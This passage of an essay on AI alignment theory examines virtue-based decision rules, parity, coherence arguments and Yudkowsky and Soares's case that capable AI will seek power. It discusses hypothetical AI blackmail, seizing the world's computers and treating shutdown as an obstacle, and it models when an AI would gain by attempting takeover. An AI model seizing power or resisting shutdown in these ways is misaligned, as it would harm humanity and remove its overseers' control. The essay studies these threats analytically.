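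His first attempt at a decision rule gives each possible act a rating for a trait such as kindness, and then adds two scores:

total = A(kindness of this act) + F(expected kindness of the agent's later acts).

Both scores have an upper limit, and F's is lower. Suppose A runs from 0 to 10 and F from 0 to 3, and an AI model working in a hospice has three options.

| Option | Act score | Future score | Total |
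|---|---|---|---|
| Sit with a frightened patient | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Blackmail an official to gain control of every hospital, then run them kindly | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cut the visit slightly short to learn how to calm such patients | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |

The agent rejects the blackmail even if it would lead to more kindness than any other act in history, because the score for its future effects can't go above 3. The agent does care about the future, since it chooses the shorter visit, but it will never give up more than 3 points of present kindness for any future.

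This protection weakens when all the decent options are poor. If the best of them scored only 4 + 0.5, the blackmail would score higher, at 5 to 4.5. Grietzer therefore relies again on the efficacy condition and holds that there is almost always an act that is very kind and also does a lot for future kindness. The limit also applies to each choice separately, so an agent could carry out a long plan of slightly unkind steps while refusing a single very unkind one.

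The ratings may be wrong, and an agent whose ratings count flattery as kindness will flatter. In the LessWrong discussion *aligning to virtues*, one participant notes that people have often taken virtues to extremes, as when courage became recklessness or religious devotion produced flagellants. The participant also worries that an agent could redescribe aggression as justice. The limits still help, because an agent that confuses flattery with kindness gains at most 3 points by arranging a future full of flattery, while a maximiser with the same confusion and no limit might remake the world to produce more flattery.

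### What remains of "no goals"

Grietzer's rule is itself a utility function, and an agent that follows it is a maximiser that would pick 9.5 over 9.49. Grietzer acknowledges in his notes that decisions of this kind fit a utility function, and in an earlier forum post, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, he called the same formula a "utility-theoretic description". He adds that a utility function can describe any pattern of behaviour.

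The claim that rational people have no goals is too strong if taken literally. A mathematician who spends seven years trying to prove a theorem has a goal and is not irrational. But Grietzer can keep a narrower claim about what an agent's score depends on. Two histories could leave the world in the same state even though the AI sat with the patient in one and blackmailed the official in the other. An agent that cared only about results would score them equally. Grietzer's agent scores the first history 6 points higher because most of its score reflects an *action-based preference*, a preference about how one acts rather than about the resulting state of the world.

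This narrower claim still matters to the argument about catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem for agents whose score depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't cover an agent like this one. Knowing that an agent has a fixed objective and great capability is therefore not enough to determine whether it is safe.

The narrower claim also has a drawback if the agent cares too little about results. One participant in *aligning to virtues* would rather put a calculating AI than an honest one in charge of air safety, because the job is to prevent crashes. Another replies that a superintelligence determined to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes and everyone able to build them. Grietzer's rule handles the second case well. Whether it handles the first well depends on the ratings, since a regulator who ignored crashes would hardly deserve a high score for kindness or care.

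### Choices with no best option

Grietzer's rule assigns a number to every act. The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many human choices don't fit such numbers. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she describes a diner who finds neither lemon sorbet nor apple pie tastier, even after whipped cream improves the pie. The diner is in the same position as the resident who still hesitated after someone added a bench to the playground.

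Chang concludes that the desserts are *on a par*, which means that we can compare them but neither is better and they are not equally good. She doesn't think the lack of a common unit explains the hesitation, because a lifetime achievement plainly contributes more to a person's life than a slice of pie, even though no unit measures both. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since people are the authority on what tastes better to them. She notes that other philosophers attribute such hesitation to indeterminacy, which could explain it without adding a fourth relation to better, worse and equally good.

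If two careers were equally good, it would be reasonable to toss a coin. Chang thinks doing so would be a mistake if they were on a par. A person can instead commit herself to one, and the commitment gives her a new reason for it.

Chang (2021), in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, complains that AI "treats values as if they were quantities like length or weight". She argues that better information about what people want would not fix this, because the design has no place for hard choices or for values that people create by choosing. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring in a human. *The Parity Model*, a page from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes her one-year project to test this in simplified models. Recruitment software, for example, would flag a hard choice between two very different candidates. The hiring committee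 would decide which qualities mattered, and its answer would also shape the software's later decisions.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, the reporter asked whether an AI without parity would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compared such an AI to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be good, but the child ends up living the parents' version of her life.

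That would be a serious loss if millions of people handed such choices to machines. But it is a different danger from an AI seizing resources, which Chang's remedy would not prevent. A machine could return every career decision to its user and still take over the power grid, because it need not treat taking the grid and leaving it alone as on a par. Her 2021 warning about takeover therefore needs a further reason to expect the machine to seek power.

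Chang's view also conflicts with Grietzer's rule. If two acts tie at 9 and one of them improves by 0.1, Grietzer's agent must choose the improved act, whereas Chang thinks the two may still be on a par. But Chang does not object to goals as such. Under her account of parity, someone who has committed herself to philosophy could still pursue it single-mindedly, even by unethical means.

### Standards in place of preferences

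*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes Chang's hard choices in a wider criticism of what it calls the "preferentist" approach. This approach holds that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. It also holds that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences, and with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

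Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Someone may prefer one research paper because it is more novel, but to judge novelty she has to know what the field had already found. Judging whether an act was helpful likewise means working out what the other person was trying to do. An AI that learns only the rankings may extend them to new cases in ways that nobody would endorse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions as a process in which people first evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against one another where they can, and finally decide. The weighing sometimes fails, for example when someone must choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom.

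Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rationality requires an agent to rank everything, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid exploitation if it chooses carefully. They want to use such gaps to make AI safer. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for sorting email and 4 for preparing a tax return. If it tries to maximize its total, it has a reason to talk its user out of doing her taxes. They would instead have the assistant rank different ways of doing the taxes but have no preference between a day of taxes and a day of email. It would work hard at whatever task it had, with no incentive to influence which task came next. They think it is unclear how developers could build this into systems at scale.

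More broadly, they propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its role, such as the role of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate those standards, and a company's written rules for its model could be a starting point.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object less than Grietzer to maximising within a task. A legal assistant built to their design might have no goal of influencing anything beyond the current case and still bribe the judge to win it, unless the standards of its role forbade bribery. Grietzer's rule would count the dishonesty against the bribe directly. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a better answer to who sets the standards. Mathematicians can judge mathematics among themselves, whereas an AI that approves mortgages affects many people who have no part in the practice of lending.

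### The mathematician who needs more computers

The efficacy condition applies only to comparisons between mathematical acts. An AI that stole computers might produce more mathematics than it could by proving any theorem, so the argument works only if stealing computers doesn't count as doing mathematics. Grietzer raises this difficulty himself. A human mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI mathematician opens a programming tool, searches the web for papers, and then "harvests Earth for compute", turning the planet into computing power. The AI stops doing mathematics somewhere in that list, but it is hard to say where.

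He offers a partial answer through *support practices*, activities such as fundraising, construction and coaching that serve another practice and have their own standards. A couple's therapist helps the marriage, but her work is separate from the couple's, and she can do it well or badly. Similarly, an AI that obtained computers for mathematicians would have to meet the standards of a good supplier, which include some respect for how mathematicians want to run their subject.

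As Grietzer points out, this protects only the practice that the AI supports. He imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that treats its clients impeccably but harvests the Earth to become a better therapist for them. To rule this out, he appeals to the general virtues, arguing that an agent should go about every practice "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly, sensitively".

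Whether that is enough depends on how the agent combines the virtues with everything else it values. Suppose an AI values kindness and mathematics, scores each by the two-part rule, and adds the results. Ordinary research earns 8 + 1 for each value, or 18 in total. Seizing the world's computers earns 0 + 3 for kindness, since the AI could be kind on a vast scale afterwards. If the AI also counts the seizure as superb mathematics, the seizure earns another 10 + 3, for a total of 16, and the AI leaves the computers alone. But if the AI also values physics, with the same scores as mathematics, ordinary research earns 27 and the seizure earns 29, so the AI seizes the computers.

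Grietzer would probably reject simple addition, because he wants the virtues to shape how an agent does mathematics and physics. One way to do this is to require a minimum level of kindness before any other score counts. The seizure would then fail that requirement, however much physics it made possible. But this minimum is a rule, and Grietzer doubts that rules would constrain an advanced AI. The alternative is to make kindness part of judging what counts as good mathematics, which works only if the AI judges well.

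His answer describes a capable agent that would leave the world's computers alone, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks capability alone would make an agent seize them. However, the agent's restraint comes only a little from its love of mathematics and mainly from its kindness and honesty. Developers would have to instil those virtues with enough weight, and in *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* Grietzer was agnostic about whether ordinary training by reward would do this. A participant in *aligning to virtues* argues that anyone who could instil virtues so reliably could probably instil concern for humanity directly, which would make the virtues unnecessary.

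Grietzer's best reply is that an agent's virtues may be more stable than its goals. He describes a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and raises its budget whenever it reports finding an enemy of democracy. The police then have an incentive to keep finding enemies, and may distort the government's purpose. A government that promoted democracy by democratic means would instead strengthen democratic habits each time it succeeded. An AI that used ruthless methods for a good goal could corrupt itself in the same way as the first government, so even a maximiser has some reason to be careful about its methods. The argument is less reassuring about a ruthless AI whose goal was bad from the start, since that AI might defeat a more scrupulous rival before its own methods did it any harm.

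## The case that capable systems are pushed towards unchecked optimisation

Grietzer describes a capable agent that would leave the world's computers alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that a superintelligence could in principle care about people. But in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and a long online supplement, they argue that current methods are very unlikely to produce one that does, because training an AI to do hard things pushes it towards relentlessly pursuing goals that nobody chose.

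The supplement page *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* outlines the argument, using the name of the AI in the book's story. As AI becomes more intelligent, it will take more initiative in pursuing its own ends. Those ends will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and even small differences will be enough for the AI to prefer a world without people.

This argument does not require a tidy objective function. The supplement page *Instrumental Convergence* predicts that a superintelligence will care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and says that such messy goals make matters worse. Showing that real minds have no single clear goal therefore does not answer the argument.

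### Why hard tasks are said to produce persistence

When Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers the world towards that outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Soares (2023) illustrates this with a blender in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

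The supplement's *The Road to Wanting* explains why this kind of behaviour is useful. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F, but it can't learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a digger wasp that left a cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she checked inside for problems. Each time, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, and she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, as many as forty times. In another colony, a wasp caught on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Similarly, a driver who knows the street map copes with a new destination better than one who has memorised a list of turns.

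In each comparison, the more flexible system reaches its outcome under a wider range of conditions. A process that selects for results, such as evolution or training, will therefore tend to favour systems that predict what their actions will do and search for actions that work. Even a little of this ability helps, so it can develop gradually.

Soares applies the same reasoning to long, difficult tasks, such as a large engineering project. These tasks are full of surprises, and a system that switched targets after each one would rarely finish. He concludes that doing well at such tasks and behaving as if you want things are "more-or-less the same fact". Soares admits that the argument is vague, and he made it when models were still poor at long tasks. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes an early example from the book. OpenAI's o1 had to retrieve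 files by breaking into computer systems, but the programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the exercise.

To a system like this, Soares warns, people who try to shut it down are one more obstacle.

The link between hard tasks and persistence is well argued, but it doesn't show how much of the world a persistent system will try to control. A chess program can steer almost any position towards checkmate, yet it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. An AI that works on the open internet has no such natural boundary, so it has to learn in training where the task ends.

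Soares also uses the same analogy to evolution as Hubinger and colleagues to argue that an AI's goal may not be the one its developers trained it towards. The supplement's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a more general reason. When an AI predicts badly, the facts reveal the mistake, and more data and computing power may correct it, but no comparable fact reveals that an AI has the wrong goal. For example, two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and becoming more skilled would not make their goals more alike.

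The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), thinks the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution could not have aimed human desires at genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human writing, so training can build on them. He grants that a system can understand a concept without caring about it.

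### Today's models and the ones companies want to build

Many critics think talk of wanting doesn't fit computers. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer science blog post responding to the book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as if it had preferences.

Some defenders answer that the theory was never meant to describe today's models. They rely on *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent whose choices do not fit a utility function can be led into losses it could have avoided. In their view, these arguments apply to any system that can reshape the world on its own, as people do, but more effectively. The hand-written program that controls an enemy in a shooting game is also called AI, but nobody fears it because it lacks this ability. If current models are harmless only because they lack it too, that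 is little evidence that the more powerful agents companies are trying to build will be harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the mathematics more cautiously. They cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that, roughly, anything pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. They add that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. They conclude that any mind that does difficult things well must be doing some predicting and some steering.

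The defenders are right that a weak system's behaviour can't settle how a stronger one will behave. But by the same reasoning, the bad behaviour of current models, including o1's persistence, is also weak evidence. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often treat a chatbot's strange outbursts as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier than they thought.

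The defenders also assume that every system capable enough to do what companies want will be the dangerous kind. Humans count against this assumption, since they are generally capable and few resemble a paperclip maximiser. Refusing to commit murder hardly hinders someone who wants to get rich. Defenders can reply that how well people achieve long-term aims depends largely on how doggedly they pursue them. But at least one defender concedes that the argument starts to break down for an agent with stronger preferences about its immediate actions than about the future, and Grietzer's agent is of this kind.

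### One unsatisfied preference

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI with many modest goals would not necessarily take what it needs and stop. People have a *satiable preference* for oxygen, meaning one that can be fully met, after which more resources add nothing. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people don't stockpile oxygen at home. The wish to make the world better is different, because there is nearly always more to do. Someone with both preferences could always use more resources, and so could an AI with a thousand satiable preferences and one that is never satisfied.

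Even an AI with a goal it can fully achieve can use endless resources if it is never quite certain that it has succeeded, or if it wants to protect its success for ever. An AI that cared only about painting one car red could keep checking the colour and building defences against anyone who might repaint the car.

This is why messy goals strengthen their case. Suppose each of an AI's preferences has a 1% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n preferences is open-ended is

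1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for ten preferences, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. Preferences that come from the same training may not be independent, so the real figure could be much lower. But adding more preferences can't make it less likely that one of them is open-ended.

This shows what an AI would take if taking it were free. An attempt to seize power may fail, however, and an AI with satiable goals has a lot to lose. Suppose an AI has a single goal, worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If it stays quiet, it is 99% sure of success. If it seizes power, it becomes 99.99% sure, but a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. With a probability p of winning, the attempt is worth 0.9999p, so the AI gains by trying only if

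0.9999p > 0.99, or p > 0.9901.

It must be more than 99% sure of winning. If an AI's score instead rises in proportion to its resources, and it has one unit of resources now and would have a million after a successful seizure, it gains by trying at any chance of success above one in a million.

Satiable goals therefore strongly deter an AI that might well lose, but barely deter one that is nearly certain to win. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about the second kind. They are as confident that a superintelligence would defeat humanity as they are that the chess engine Stockfish will beat any human player. The calculation is more reassuring about earlier systems that are capable enough to try but could easily fail.

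How much comfort depends on what the AI can expect if it does nothing and what happens to it if it fails.

| Situation | Chance of reaching the goal by staying quiet | Chance after a failed attempt | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 99% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Failure costs little | 99% | 90% | 90.1% |
| People may soon replace the AI | 50% | 0% | 50.0% |

The last row matches a worry in *Instrumental Convergence*. People could build a rival superintelligence at any time, which might push a young AI into acting before it was ready.

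The same method shows how much a single open-ended preference matters. Suppose an AI gets 100 points from satiable preferences, which it can keep by staying quiet. It also has an open-ended preference whose value rises towards 1 point as its resources grow but never reaches it. If it tries to take control of the universe, winning is worth about 101 points and losing is worth 0, so it again needs a 99% chance of winning. If control were instead worth a million extra points, a chance of about 0.01% would be enough. An AI that cares only slightly about an unsatisfied preference will not risk much for it, even though Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one unsatisfied preference leaves the whole set unsatisfied.

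The AI in these examples has no objection to seizing power itself. Carlsmith calls such an objection "inhibition", meaning an AI's dislike of the methods it would have to use, and lists it among four factors that decide whether an AI goes rogue. The others are "satisfaction", how content the AI is with its best peaceful option; "ambition", how much it wants the power on offer; and "failure aversion", how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt. Suppose the AI in the original example dislikes seizing power by just 0.01. Certain victory is then worth 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899, less than the 0.99 it gets by staying quiet, so it never tries. The same dislike would make almost no difference to the AI that stood to gain a million units. Carlsmith also acknowledges the familiar worry that an AI with inhibitions may find another route to power that it doesn't object to.

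Yudkowsky and Soares also expect trouble from an AI that can be fully satisfied. Satisfying it might take a whole solar system, or it might fear that people would build a rival. It might also ruin the Earth just because its work starts here. Chimpanzees are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligence would give up little by leaving humanity alone, so a small amount of concern for people might be enough to save them, though they doubt that people would like how such an AI treated them.

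*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful. It argues that AI systems' unintended preferences will quite plausibly be easy to satisfy, with a desire for reward as a leading candidate. It recommends that developers consider satisfying such preferences, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, because refusing makes an enemy of a system that might have cooperated. In the example above, satisfying them would keep the value of staying quiet near 99%. The policy would do little about an AI with a heavily weighted open-ended preference, and nobody yet knows which kind training will tend to produce.

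### Lazy agents and hard-working servants

Developers might try to make an AI that is too lazy to take over the world. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine someone who hates work and sees a reasonable chance to create a servant who will do all of it for ever. That person has a strong motive to build the servant. Someone who merely stops when the job is done has a weaker motive, but may still find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

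The satisficer in the clinic had the same weakness, because the ten-hour plan also met its standard. An AI that accepts any adequate result likewise has no reason to reject a servant that maximises, unless its standard excludes one. But the servant might not share its goals, which is a reason not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect an AI to improve itself only as far as it can keep its preferences intact. A lazy AI that couldn't reliably control a servant might therefore do the work itself.

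They also think laziness looks safer than it is because lazy people have so little power. They ask people who say they have no grand ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a friendly genie offered to do it and truthfully listed the side effects. Anyone who says yes was held back mainly by the effort, which greater intelligence reduces.

Their main reason for pessimism is that they think "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than an instruction to push a little but not too much. The second instruction needs several additions, including that the AI must not build anything else that pushes harder and must not go to extremes to make sure it has pushed exactly the right amount. If one of these additions were missing, an AI that followed the second instruction could still do enormous damage while technically holding back.

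A thermostat is an obvious counterexample, but it stops heating at 70°F only because it is too simple to check whether its thermometer is right or plan how to keep the house warm next year. The authors' claim is about systems that can do such things, and they base it on a "recurring lesson" of research on the problem. They don't offer a proof on that page, and they present what follows as prediction. They expect that even a large international effort to train restraint into an AI would produce "something like a surface patch", which would fail as the AI became able to cure cancer or began to modify itself. They also guess that companies won't make the effort, because persistent agents are more profitable.

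In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* and the discussion below it, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes how an AI's restraint could wear off. He imagines millions of AI models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, where they must invent new fields of science without human help. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by whether the ideas achieve results, which makes the test in effect an objective function. As the models learned more from this test, the decency they absorbed from human writing would become a smaller part of what drives them.

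Participants in the discussion doubt that the test must be so narrow. One suggests that developers could keep training the models' character as they learn, and notes that people pursuing a subgoal often notice when it starts to conflict with their deeper values. Another proposes that equally capable AI models could judge whether behaviour was deceptive. Byrnes replies that character training works because models stay close to the human text they were first trained on, and that under strong training a model would learn to fool a fixed judge. His argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI's character will survive any amount of further learning, but it is weaker as a prediction of ruthlessness because it depends on how developers would train a system that nobody has yet specified.

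### When the objective is only slightly wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires even small errors in an AI's goals to be fatal, because training might get the goals nearly right. Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile in this way. If the inhabitants of a future had all our values but never got bored, for example, they might replay one excellent experience for ever.

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) sets out the best general argument he has found for this, a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. Let U be what people truly value and V a slightly wrong copy. Among ordinary options, U and V rise and fall together. A powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger set of options, where U and V may no longer be correlated. If so, a top score on V gives no information about U, and the expected value of the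 result is no higher than that of an option picked at random. Since a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people, the optimised future would be worth almost nothing too.

Carlsmith finds the argument incomplete because it doesn't explain when or why the connection breaks. A simple case shows how much depends on this. Suppose U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of r, and we measure each in standard deviations above its average. An option that scores v on V then has an expected U of

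r × v.

With r = 0.9, an option 6 standard deviations above average on V is, on average, 5.4 above on U, and harder optimisation raises the expected U further. With r = 0, the expected U stays average however high the score on V. A small error in V therefore leads to disaster only if the search also reaches options where the error dominates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified one way this happens, which is when V leaves out something that competes for resources with the things V includes. Yudkowsky's example of boredom also removes an ingredient of value, so it applies less to an AI that has every ingredient but weighs some of them slightly wrongly.

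Carlsmith also points out that the argument seems to apply to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power one group would aim for a universe of bliss and the other for an empty one. If tiny differences in values are fatal under extreme optimisation, most people would be like paperclip maximisers to one another. If people are different because their desires level off once they have enough, developers could try to give an AI desires that level off too. Carlsmith himself thinks that plenty of people would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips.

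In his 2025 reply to the book, Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of almost no value, but he denies that developers need to build an AI with such goals. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, and its motives could be quite strange as long as it refused in the situations it met. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it misclassifies odd pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to reject power.

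### What they argue and what they predict

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that persistence helps with hard tasks, that a set of preferences can never be fully satisfied if even one is open-ended, and that a lazy AI could still build a hard-working successor. They use analogies and early examples to support their predictions that training will leave AI systems with strange, open-ended goals and that any restraint will fail at high capability. A review in Lawfare finds their thesis unproven because they don't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The last question matters a great deal if early systems can help make later ones safe, as Carlsmith hopes.

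People also disagree about which tasks require a dangerous agent. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, another review of the book, quotes a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper arguing that some tasks require an AI with enough goal-directedness and general ability to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. The reviewer finds the reasoning coherent but has very different intuitions about which tasks those are, and thinks neither side can do much more than offer comparisons.

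Eric Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* offers a better comparison. People already carry out enormous projects through organisations, which divide the work, delegate authority and review the results without controlling what their members want. AI models could work in the same way. Each would still need some of the persistence that Soares describes to finish its part, but none would have to steer the whole project. The arrangement would be safe only if the models reviewing the work did not collude with the models doing it.

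## Whether a rational agent must maximise a utility function

Defenders of these scenarios who set aside how today's models behave expect stronger systems to be coherent, and coherent systems to maximise a utility function. If they are right, any agent that avoids senseless losses maximises a utility function, so critics can't say the idea of a maximiser comes only from a habit of thought. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this argument in 2007. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

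Yudkowsky grants that the popularity of expected utility in textbooks is no reason to expect an AI to use it. He argues instead from examples in which agents whose choices fit no utility function lose things they themselves want.

### Paying to go in circles

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. It starts with A and $10.

| Trade | What the agent then has |
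|---|---|
| None yet | A and $10 |
| Pays $1 to swap A for B | B and $9 |
| Pays $1 to swap B for C | C and $8 |
| Pays $1 to swap C for A | A and $7 |

The agent wanted every trade, yet it ends up with what it started with, minus three dollars, and it will repeat the cycle until its money runs out. This is a *money pump*. As with the town's circular votes, no set of scores fits the agent's preferences. Yudkowsky's version uses pizza toppings and a single penny. He calls such behaviour a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Here, refusing every trade is better.

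An agent can also lose out without having circular preferences. Yudkowsky's Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and one orange, because she valued an orange at four apples when buying and at less when selling. Similarly, suppose a hospital administrator cares only about saving lives. He pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could save more people with the same money. If he never misses an improvement like that, his choices will roughly fit some consistent price for a life, even if he would be appalled to name one.

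Yudkowsky brings in probability with a version of the Allais paradox, which consists of two choices between gambles.

| Choice | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

Most people take A in the first choice and B in the second. Let u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let winning nothing have a utility of 0. The first preference requires

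u₁ > 0.9u₅,

and the second requires 0.45u₅ > 0.5u₁, which is the same as

0.9u₅ > u₁.

These can't both be true. To show how the inconsistency can lose the player money, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch that starts at A. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets the option from the first choice that the switch is set to. Before the toss she faces the second choice, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she faces the first choice and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, so she has spent two pennies to end up where she started.

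A player might reply that she values the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings have some value, but doubts that a minute of comfort should determine a choice about millions of dollars or people's lives.

He concludes that an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must be harming itself somewhere. A powerful AI may make mistakes too subtle for people to notice, so it will still look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. In a footnote, he describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and he refers readers to other people's results for the real mathematics.

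### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The best known of these results is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are options whose possible results have given probabilities, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
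- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

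To assign utilities, we can give the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a seaside holiday and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the holiday has a utility of 0.7. By independence, the agent can swap the holiday for that gamble wherever the holiday appears, so a coin toss between the holiday and the worst outcome is as good as a 35% chance of the best. Multiplying utilities by probabilities is a way of calculating the result of these swaps.

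The theorem does not show that any real agent meets the four conditions, or that an agent which breaks one will lose anything. The agent doesn't have to calculate with the numbers, which only summarise its preferences, and those preferences can be about anything. To draw a prediction about AI from the theorem, a defender has to show that agents lose something by breaking the conditions and that advanced systems will avoid that loss.

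Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that anyone has proved the first of these claims. He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety usually cite. Several resemble von Neumann and Morgenstern's and are not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments, which construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict only an agent's beliefs about probabilities. The most promising is the complete class theorem, under which an agent avoids dominated strategies only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

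In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality and offers money pumps for the first three that he considers compelling. Thornley replies that money pumps aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent will respond to the offers. Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so Thornley focuses on that axiom.

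### The egg and the wedding album

Completeness rules out the kind of hesitation that Chang finds in hard choices. In Thornley's example, an agent has no preference between A, a Fabergé egg, and B, a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A−, the egg minus one dollar, but the lost dollar doesn't settle the comparison with the album, so the agent has no preference between A− and B either. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, as distinct from exact indifference.

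In the pump, which he credits to Chang, the agent starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. It may also accept a second offer, to swap B for A−. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

Thornley's agent avoids the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. It turned down A when it swapped the egg for the album. Since A− is worse than A, it refuses the second swap and keeps the album.

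This policy would be less attractive if it sometimes forced the agent to choose an option it liked less. Thornley shows that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between X and Y. The policy forbids X because X is worse than A. If Y were worse than X, both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

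A simpler policy, trading only for something strictly better, also defeats this pump, but it can make the agent miss an improvement. If someone offers B for A and then A plus a dollar for B, an agent with the simpler policy refuses the first trade and never gets the extra dollar. Thornley's policy allows both trades.

Gustafsson rejects this way out because he thinks the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available to the agent. Once the egg is gone, it shouldn't matter that the agent could have kept it. Thornley answers that a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. But an AI that can avoid losses by remembering its past choices has a good reason to remember them.

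The Allais player can avoid exploitation in a similar way. If she pays the first penny and then leaves the switch at B after the coin lands tails, she has paid for the gamble she preferred at the start. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, defends the broader claim that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. But once the coin has landed, the player prefers the certain million, so leaving the switch at B goes against her current preference, whereas Thornley's agent never acts against its current preferences.

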